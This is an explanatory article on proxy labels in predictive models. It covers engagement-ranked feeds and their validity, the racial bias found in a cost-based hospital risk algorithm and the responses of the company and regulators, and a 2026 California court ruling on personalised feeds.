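# Proxy labels: when predicted preference or engagement stands in for what people want, need or can do

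## What a proxy label is and how engagement is predicted

Organisations use predictive models to help make decisions about people in medicine, hiring, lending, criminal justice and online media. Developers train such a model on many past examples, each paired with an outcome, and the model learns to estimate that outcome for new people. In machine learning, this outcome is called a *label*.

The label is rarely the thing the organisation wants to know. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need care, but the data it has are billing records. An employer wants to find people who will do a job well, but has old performance reviews written by managers. A social media company wants to show people interesting posts, but has a log of their clicks. Developers train the model on the outcome they have data for, and others then treat its output as a fact about the patient, applicant or user.

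An *attribute* is the property of a person that a decision should depend on, such as need, interest, ability or benefit. A *proxy label* is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of the attribute. The *measurement gap* is the difference between the two, and it remains even when a model predicts the proxy label perfectly.

Social scientists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because much of what they study, such as intelligence, political ideology and social class, can't be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains their approach for people who build software. A researcher infers the hidden property from observable ones using a *measurement model*, which is a set of assumptions about how they are related. The crudest measurement model for socioeconomic status sets it equal to income. That works tolerably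 for a chief executive and a barista, but badly for an artist with a large fortune and small earnings. A company that treats clicks as interest has adopted a similarly crude measurement model, interest = clicks, usually without writing it down.

Some gap between a proxy and what it stands for is almost unavoidable. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2022 synthesis of research on recommenders, notes that a measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value, so most metrics are proxies. The size of the gap matters, as does whether it varies between people or items.

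### From logged actions to a ranked feed

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. *Engagement* means recorded actions on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. *Predicted engagement* is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to engage with an item, or how much they will. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written by platform staff and academics, reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement.

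The process runs in a circle:

1. The platform logs what each person does with each item. The volume is enormous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* works out that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos.
2. Developers train a model on the log to estimate, for a given person and item, the probability of each action.
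3. When the person opens the app, a fast and rough filter cuts the available items down to a few hundred candidates.
4. The model estimates the action probabilities for each candidate, and the system combines them into one number, the *ranking score*.
5. The person sees the items with the highest scores, and the platform logs what happens next.

For step 4 the usual formula is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × pₐ(u, i)

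Here u is the person, i the item and a an action such as a click or a reply. The term pₐ(u, i) is the predicted probability that u takes action a on i, and wₐ is the weight the company has given to that action. For instance, in the code X has published for its "For You" feed, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) predicts the probabilities, and the final score is a weighted combination of them. A full ranking system often has hundreds of other terms, such as those that stop one prolific poster from filling the screen.

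The weights can determine which post ranks higher. Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1, a like 5 and a reply 10 (invented figures). A post with probabilities of 10% for a click, 2% for a like and 0.1% for a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.21. A second post with probabilities of 6%, 1% and 2% scores 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.31. The second post ranks higher because of its predicted replies, even though it is less likely to be clicked or liked and 98 in 100 people are expected not to reply.

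Many companies would like to choose the weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning that people keep coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find those weights, because experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by unrecorded differences between users. They also point out that "platforms maximise engagement" can refer to four levels of objective: a company's headline goal, such as daily active users or revenue; teams' goals over six to twelve months; the results of one- or two-week experiments that engineers use to decide whether to launch a feature; and the terms of the ranking formula. Only the ranking formula is used when the software chooses the next post. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the formula relies on engagement because nobody can trace a contented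 user or a dollar of revenue back to one choice about one post, whereas every post shown yields an immediate record of whether the user acted on it.

Predicting engagement requires no concept of interest. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million customers and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The leading entrants all used an early method called *matrix factorisation*. It starts with a table that has a row for each customer and a column for each film, with most cells empty. The algorithm finds a short list of numbers for each customer and each film that, when multiplied together, roughly reproduce the filled cells, then uses those numbers to fill in the rest. One number may turn out to track comedy, but the algorithm doesn't identify it as comedy. Customers chose to give these ratings, so the ratings were closer to opinions than clicks are. Social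 platforms have billions of posts and need other techniques, but they still work from records of who did what. Many use these records to place users and posts as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where closeness represents a likely match.

The log is never a neutral sample of a person's behaviour, because step 5 feeds step 1. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop from behaviour to data, algorithm, exposure and back to behaviour, and argues that researchers should distinguish between what people do, what they prefer and what they value. Small early differences in exposure can grow as the loop repeats. The habit of treating action as proof of preference is based on the economic theory of revealed preference, which has arguments in its favour.

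### Prediction error and measurement gap

When someone uses predicted clicks as an estimate of how many people will be glad to have read an article, the total error splits exactly into two parts:

predicted clicks − glad readers = (predicted clicks − actual clicks) + (actual clicks − glad readers)

The first bracket is the prediction error and the second is the measurement gap. More data, a larger model or better engineering can reduce the prediction error, but they don't change the measurement gap, because neither of its terms depends on the model.

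Take two articles, each shown to 100 people.

| | Article A | Article B |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 12 | 20 |
| People who are glad they read it | 9 | 4 |
| Measurement gap | 3 | 16 |

A perfect click predictor predicts 20 clicks per 100 readers for B and only 12 for A, so it selects B. Across a million readers, selecting B produces 80,000 more clicks but 50,000 fewer glad readers.

Now suppose that the platform is new and its model is poor. It predicts 14 clicks for A and 13 for B, so it chooses A, the article that more people are glad to have read. Its total error for B is 13 − 4 = 9, made up of a prediction error of −7 and a measurement gap of 16. With more data, the prediction for B rises to the correct 20, so the prediction error falls to zero and the total error grows to 16. The platform now predicts clicks more accurately, but it reliably chooses B, the article that fewer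 people are glad to have read.

Ranking by clicks can mislead when the gap between clicking and being glad of it varies with the kind of item, as it does when one headline describes its article and another teases. If the gap is the same size for every item, the order doesn't change. In the example, three quarters of the people who click A are glad they did, compared with only a fifth of those who click B. If more than 45% of B's clickers had been glad, B would have had both more clicks and more glad clickers than A, and ranking by clicks would have put the better item first.

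Prediction error is also far from zero. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people engage with under 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with only a little over 5% on TikTok. Forecasts for a single person and a single post are therefore rough, though they can be accurate across millions of people. A company that switches to a survey label may narrow the measurement gap but increase the prediction error, and it has to find out which effect is larger. Questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately than behavioural signals, but they are sparse, while behavioural signals are plentiful and easy to collect, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026). One platform at the workshop of Cunningham and colleagues reported that the correlation between its models' predictions of survey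 answers and people's actual answers is typically only about 0.2.

The "Oracle Test" is a thought experiment that isolates the measurement gap. Chouldechova and co-authors devised it for software that screens reports of child maltreatment. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy label with perfect accuracy, then list the worries that remain. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend the test in *Ground(less) Truth* and explain why it works. Building a predictive model involves two steps, measurement (choosing what will stand for the attribute) and prediction (estimating that stand-in from the available data). Developers can use held-back data to check prediction but not measurement, because those data contain the proxy label too.

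### Tests of validity

*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measurement as the attribute it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach combine tests used by psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists into one scheme. It starts with reliability, which means that repeated measurement gives similar results. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose "value-added" score, computed from pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability hardly changes that much in a year, so the score must have reflected something else. The scheme then covers seven aspects of validity, one of which, content validity, has three parts. The table applies each test to clicks as a measure of interest.

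| Test | What it asks | An example about clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measurement stay the same while the attribute does? | A reader clicks on a headline on Monday and ignores it on Thursday, with no change of interest. |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Football supporters click on football news more than other people do. |
| Content: contestedness | Does the attribute have rival meanings? | "Interest" can mean a moment's curiosity or a concern of many years. |
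| Content: substantive validity | Does the measure include what belongs to the attribute, and only that? | Accidental taps count, while a reader who learns enough from the headline leaves no trace. |
| Content: structural validity | Does the formula match the way the parts relate? | Ten clicks on one breaking story count as ten times the interest of one click. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same attribute? | People who click on gardening articles also name gardening when a survey asks about their interests. |
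| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else? | The same article gets more clicks at the top of the page than at the bottom. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in the measure? | People who click on running articles later enter races. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the attribute? | Clicks on mortgage articles rise when people start to look for a house. |
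| Consequential validity | What happens once people use it? | Editors write vaguer headlines to win clicks, and a click then reveals less about interest. |

Predictive validity requires a link between clicks and something outside the click log. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy figures that engineers report, but a model that forecasts next week's clicks from last week's has only shown accuracy on new data for the same label. Evidence of convergent validity can also be weak. Clicks probably agree with time spent on the page, but that agreement establishes little if nobody has validated time spent. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar case, in which two criminal risk scores tend to agree because both treat arrests as crimes.

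They insist that validity is a matter of degree, and no single row of the table is enough to establish it. Contestedness differs from the other difficulties because it involves a dispute about values, which no statistic can resolve. For example, two people may disagree about whether clicks measure interest because one means curiosity and the other means lasting concern.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) offers a test of whether an algorithm predicts a different quantity from the one its users intend. The test requires only observable proxy outcomes, so it can be used even when nobody has observed the target attribute. It is motivated by the risk that standard evaluation will approve an algorithm that is accurate on the proxy but invalid for the target.

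In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to estimate how strongly each action signals that a person values an item. They used three days of notification data from Twitter (now X) and assumed that nobody who valued a notification would press the app's "See less often" button. With that assumption and a diagram of which actions depend on which, they used a statistical model to infer how strongly the other actions signal value. A click raised the probability that a person values a notification from a starting value of 0.5 to 0.652, watching a video raised it to 0.772, following a link to 0.836 and replying to 0.932.

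Those figures depend heavily on the diagram. People often open a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. When the model left out that connection, the probability that a person valued a notification they had clicked came out at 0.316, which would make a click evidence that they did not value it. The researchers kept the version whose results matched their expectations, which is a legitimate test of internal structure but a weak one by itself. The order of the actions is therefore more trustworthy than the exact probabilities. Milli and colleagues also warn that even an explicit "favourite" can mislead, because people use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

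### How a label comes to differ from the attribute

The tests can reveal a gap but not its cause. To find the cause, Guerdan and colleagues look at how the training data was produced. Their diagram includes an unobserved attribute (Y\*), a recorded proxy label (Y), the facts available to the model, further facts that only a human decision-maker sees, and the past decision itself. Arrows show what influences what. They designed the diagram for tools that advise judges, doctors or social workers, and excluded systems that take a sequence of actions over time. Applying it to a feed therefore goes beyond its intended use, but it fits fairly well. They distinguish five sources of bias.

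In the simplest case, *outcome measurement error*, the label records something other than the attribute it stands in for. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data show who was arrested again. A click on an irritating headline is another example.

*Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for some people. A court can learn whether a released defendant is arrested again or fails to appear, but a defendant in jail has no chance to do either. A platform likewise learns whether someone clicks on an article only if it has shown it to them.

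*Selection bias* arises because past decisions about people were not random. Models that predict re-arrest perform worse for groups that judges historically denied bail, because the records contain fewer of their outcomes. When a feed has learned to show someone football, there is little evidence about whether they would like opera, so the feed may keep showing football.

*Intervention effects* occur when the decision changes the outcome. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health, which moves the proxy label and the attribute in opposite directions. If a school tutors its weakest pupils and many of them pass, a model trained on those results will predict that weak pupils are at low risk. A feed also changes outcomes, because placing an article at the top of the screen attracts clicks to it.

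*Confounding* means that something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may treat a patient because of a test result that the model never receives, and the illness behind that result also affects how the patient fares. Confounding is less likely in feeds when software makes every choice from logged inputs, but it occurs when an editor promotes a story because everyone is already discussing it.

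Outcome measurement error can affect any label. The other four problems arise only when the decision influences the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it. They don't arise when someone guesses the number of jellybeans in a jar, because the guess doesn't change the number. Decisions on loans, bail, medical treatment and what to show in a feed all affect the outcome or whether anyone sees it. These decisions require predicting what would happen under a particular choice, and the relevant choice depends on the purpose. Tutoring organisers need to know how a pupil would do *without* help, while a lender needs to know how an applicant would do *with* the loan. Past records show only what happened after the decision someone made. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that a model trained on outcomes under old decisions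 can't reliably estimate the outcome under a new one if the decision affects the outcome.

Outcome measurement error therefore needs a different remedy from selective labels and selection bias. A platform can reduce the last two by showing a small share of items at random, because it then learns about clicks it would otherwise never have seen. The new records are still clicks, so the outcome measurement error is unchanged.

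Even a sound prediction of risk may be a poor proxy for benefit, because the people most likely to fail are not necessarily the ones help would change most. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe mixed results from education. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on student success, but in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Liu, Raji and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a prediction by the decisions and outcomes that follow from it.

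Few studies of how people work with predictive models address these questions. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that 66 treated the proxy label as identical to the attribute it stood for, gave the human and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions had no effect on outcomes. Only one of the other six examined outcome measurement error, and none manipulated intervention effects. Among other checks, they recommend training a model on one proxy label and testing how well its predictions match several others that experts also consider reasonable, which requires little beyond existing records. A news site could train a model on clicks and test it against saved articles, return visits and answers to a short survey. If the model does well only on clicks, it has probably learned something specific to clicking.

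## Health care spending used as a label for medical need

Medical records offer a rare chance to compare a proxy label with the attribute it stands for. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the risk scores a commercial algorithm had given almost 50,000 patients of a large American academic hospital. They also had the patients' later medical costs, as well as test results and diagnoses showing how ill the patients were.

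The hospital used the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that it is greatest for the patients with the greatest need, and developers use future cost as the measure of need. The industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

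The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims. They included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Two thresholds determined what happened next:

- Above the 97th percentile of risk, the hospital automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
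- Above the 55th percentile, it referred the patient to their primary care doctor, who received background information and a prompt to consider the programme.

The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

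### Equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was *calibrated* across race, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E is the average. The researchers ran the test with cost as the outcome, and then with health, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

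| Outcome in the following year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of risk scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same algorithm score had similar costs, with differences of 3% in one comparison and 4% in another. But the same score did not indicate the same level of health, because at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

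Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier clinical research to calculate that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

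They then simulated how the disparity affected places in the programme. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and replaced the White patient whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but it isn't a forecast of what a better label would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a model makes its predictions. It also never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold.

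### Why the cost label hid need

Because the algorithm was trained to predict cost, it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But the hospital's Black patients generated less spending than equally ill White patients, so the predictions understated Black patients' need relative to that of White patients.

In an invented example, a White patient costs $1,000 a year plus $2,000 for each chronic condition, while a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. Among patients who cost $9,000, White patients have four conditions and Black patients have about five. A model that predicts $9,000 for all of them predicts cost correctly but gives the same score to people with different needs.

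The actual gap in spending was close to the one in this example. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144. Simple averages don't show this gap because Black patients in the sample had more active conditions, 1.9 on average against 1.2 for White patients. Overall, Black patients cost more, $8,442 a year against $7,540.

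The type of care also differed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). At the same level of health, they had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency care and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad explanations from earlier research. Even with insurance, poorer patients face obstacles to getting care, such as transport, distance, and the demands of work or childcare. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or through patients' distrust of the health system. A trial in Oakland, California, randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital data can't show how much each explanation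 contributes.

The Oracle Test would have revealed the problem, since even a perfect predictor of cost would underestimate Black patients' need. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this underestimate.

### What happened with other labels

Cost was a conventional choice of label. Insurance claims record it well, sicker patients generally cost more, and one aim of the programme was to save money. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

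To find out how much the choice of label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models all excluded race and differed only in their label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

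| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but all three predicted the other labels reasonably well. Switching the label from total cost to active conditions reduced the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of conditions captured by 4.3. It also nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have found the three models similar and had little reason to think the choice mattered.

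The researchers also contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on past data, which Obermeyer and colleagues described as a first step. They hoped to include improvements in a later version of the product.

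### Whether doctors corrected the scores

The algorithm didn't make the final decision for most patients, so doctors could in principle have noticed who was sicker than their score suggested. The people who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample's patient-years, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared that share with the results of several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

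If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each percentile of risk, keeping the actual enrolment rate for that percentile, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black, which is statistically indistinguishable from the actual share. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile, the share would have been 26.9%. If it had ignored the original score and enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, the share would have been 29.2%.

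Doctors therefore corrected little of the disparity. The comparison is not entirely fair to them, because the simulations left out administrative rules that also affected enrolment, such as rules about which practice a patient attended. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a doctor's review makes the choice of label unimportant.

### Limits of the evidence

The original data came from one hospital, so the findings might not hold elsewhere. The manufacturer's replication largely removes this concern for the main finding, at least among people with commercial insurance. The replication didn't cover the comparison of the three labels or the analysis of doctors' decisions, which still rest on data from the one hospital.

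Diagnoses also depend on access to care, which is a more difficult problem. A patient who never sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that when a model treats an untested patient as healthy, the label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease. If Black patients were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true difference in illness was probably larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The laboratory results are somewhat reassuring because they measure severity directly, but they too exist only for patients who had the tests. Training a model on diagnoses instead of cost may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

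The assumption that need equals benefit is the weakest part of the argument for any of the labels. The study measured how ill patients were, but not how much the programme helped them, and the sickest patients are not always the ones it would help most. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, evidence indicates that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations. They don't reduce costs overall, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. This makes total cost a weaker choice than avoidable cost or active conditions, but it doesn't settle which of those two labels is better. A trial would need to compare the programme's effect on different kinds of patients to settle that.

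The study does establish that cost was a biased measure of illness. It provides weaker evidence about exactly who should have received the places.

### How the company and regulators responded

The paper didn't name the algorithm's manufacturer, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance group UnitedHealth. The product was called Impact Pro. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said hospitals were meant to use the cost model alongside many other pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures are evidence against that defence, though only for one hospital.

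On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth responded that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. That was correct, and the study's own calibration test supported it, but it only addressed prediction error. The officials had complained about the measurement gap between cost and medical need.

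Other vendors used the study to distinguish their own products. Arcadia said that its score combined predictions of spending, avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. Milliman (2020) used the study's definition of bias to test two of its diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of bias. Both companies had a commercial interest in these claims.

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the rule applies to any provider that receives Medicare payments. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains the rule's two parts. A general ban on discrimination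 through "patient care decision support tools" took effect in July 2024. Since May 2025, providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs.

The duty's focus on inputs is poorly suited to the cost algorithm. A hospital that checked whether the tool used race would have found that it didn't. The tool did use age and sex, which could bring it within the duty, but examining how it used them would not have revealed the problem with the label. The general ban is not limited to tools that use particular inputs.

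In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but said it would keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination. In July, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability, which covers discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It will now consider statistical disparities only as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period. A label like cost is hard to challenge under a test of intent, because developers can choose it for ordinary reasons and leave race out of the model.

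### Later research on choosing a label

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they had detailed health records for tens of thousands of patients. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues developed AEquity, a method meant to detect a biased label from a much smaller sample (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, 2025).

AEquity uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The method estimates how many examples the network needs to learn the patterns in a group of patients. It does this separately for Black and White patients with the same label, such as "high risk". If the two estimates differ substantially, the label probably groups together different kinds of patients.

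Gulamali and colleagues applied the method to 1,024 patients from the health care costs case, half of them Black and half White. Among patients classed as high risk by total cost, the gap between the groups was 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant gap. For active chronic conditions, the gap was not significantly different from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). Active chronic conditions were therefore the preferable label by this method, as in the original study, even though models could predict all three labels about equally well. Among low-risk patients, every label produced a gap, but the gap for active conditions was again the smallest.

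The reanalysis is better evidence for the method than for the original finding. Gulamali and colleagues used publicly available data, and the public version of the hospital's records is a synthetic dataset that imitates the real one. AEquity can identify a label that treats the groups differently, but it can't confirm that a label measures need, because a label that misrepresents both groups in the same way would produce no gap. It also requires alternative labels to compare. The researchers didn't test for label bias in their chest X-ray data because it contained no better labels.

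Another approach is to change the inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same hospital programme and examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a model identifies. This choice matters because some inputs predict spending for reasons unrelated to illness. Living near a specialist clinic, for instance, might raise a patient's costs without making the patient sicker. Including distance to the clinic as an input would improve cost predictions but could worsen the selection of patients by need.

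Researchers have also proposed better documentation. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) presented 29 recommendations for people who compile or use health data, with the cost algorithm as their leading example. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Alderman and colleagues recommend openness about a dataset's limitations, but acknowledge that even error-free records would reflect inequalities in society. The hospital's cost data, for example, could be completely accurate and still understate need.

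Adebamowo and colleagues make a stronger criticism, arguing that cost would have passed a conventional check of construct or predictive validity because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. They want reviewers to ask first whether the proxy tracks the intended attribute in every population where the model will operate.

Their argument is convincing as a description of routine practice. Cost correlates strongly with health, and the cost model identified a group with far more than its share of chronic conditions, so it could easily have passed a check on the whole population. The argument is less convincing as a criticism of validity testing in general. If the attribute being measured is need, a validity test should compare cost with independent measures of need, separately for each group. Obermeyer and colleagues did this, and cost failed the test. The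 main difficulty is that reviewers have to decide in advance which groups to compare, so they would miss a gap between groups they hadn't thought to examine.

Patients can sometimes provide a better label. Adebamowo and colleagues describe a study by Pierson and co-authors, who trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients experienced rather than the severity grade a radiologist would assign. The model's predictions accounted for substantially more of the racial disparity in pain than standard grades did. The X-rays contained information about patients' pain that the radiologists' grades left out.

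## Why a predicted feed is taken to show what its users want

On 5 August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused to block a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for children. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, had argued that choosing posts for each user is a form of speech. Davila disagreed, writing that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

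The systems in the case predict engagement, but his sentence is about interests. Companies, users and critics also often treat predicted engagement as evidence of people's interests, and some of their reasons are better than others.

### The California ruling

The law is SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which the governor signed in September 2024. PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose as judge finds minors feeds are not protected*, a marketing trade site's account of the 22-page order, lists three provisions that the state may now enforce:

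- A platform may not show an "addictive feed" to someone it knows is a minor without a parent's verifiable consent.
- It must let parents limit a child's daily time on such a feed. The limit is one hour unless a parent changes it.
- It must let parents switch a child's default feed to one that doesn't use information about the child, apart from age, to rank posts.

From January 2027, platforms must also assess whether users are minors, under rules that California's attorney general has to write. The attorney general points out that young users can still search for posts, follow particular accounts and see a chronological feed.

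The definition of an "addictive feed" covers any feed of users' posts that a service selects or orders using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as search results and private messages. It doesn't mention addiction or engagement, so a feed ranked by people's stored answers to a satisfaction survey would apparently count as "addictive" too. Like the federal duty on health care tools that use race or age as inputs, the law's coverage depends on the data that go into a model, regardless of the label the model predicts.

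The companies based their challenge on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court (2024) compared Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage to a newspaper's opinion page. It said the companies make protected expressive choices when they use their content rules to decide which posts to show and in what order. But the majority said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want".

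That footnote mattered when NetChoice, a trade association, challenged SB 976 on its members' behalf. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected most of the challenge in September 2025, partly because the claim about feeds depended on how each company's algorithm worked. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) wrote that personalised algorithms might express a platform's own message, or "might reflect users' revealed preferences to them". The companies then sued individually and described their systems.

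Davila used those descriptions to divide each system into two stages. The first removes posts that break the platform's rules. He accepted that this stage is expressive, because people write the rules and the rules carry what he called a "moral valence". The second stage ranks the remaining posts. Meta, for example, ranks them using predictions such as p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion).

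Davila found no message in the second stage. In his example, a platform promotes cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because anyone in the boardroom has decided that cats are good (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). The companies replied that their engineers make expressive choices when they build and tune these systems, including the choice to aim for engagement. Davila answered that setting such a goal is not a message on its own, because the company still hasn't chosen what to convey.

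The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the outcome. The companies appealed the following week. TikTok argued that, under his reasoning, a government could stop the *New York Times* from recommending stories based on readers' expressed interests, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions*. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila then declined to suspend the law during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm. In October, California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

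### Interest and scrolling

What interests a user can differ from what keeps them scrolling. Someone may follow a quarrel between strangers for twenty minutes without caring about them or the subject, while someone with a lifelong interest in gardening may read one useful article and close the app. Predicted engagement is a fairly direct measure of what keeps people scrolling, but a doubtful one of what interests them.

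Davila's order moves between engagement and interest within a paragraph. He first describes algorithms that suggest content they anticipate will be "engaging, or 'interesting' to users", as if the two words were interchangeable. He then says that the models assess what will "keep these same users engaged", and he uses the mirror comparison two lines later. The word "perceived" is also unclear, since it could mean interests as the users see them or as the software estimates them.

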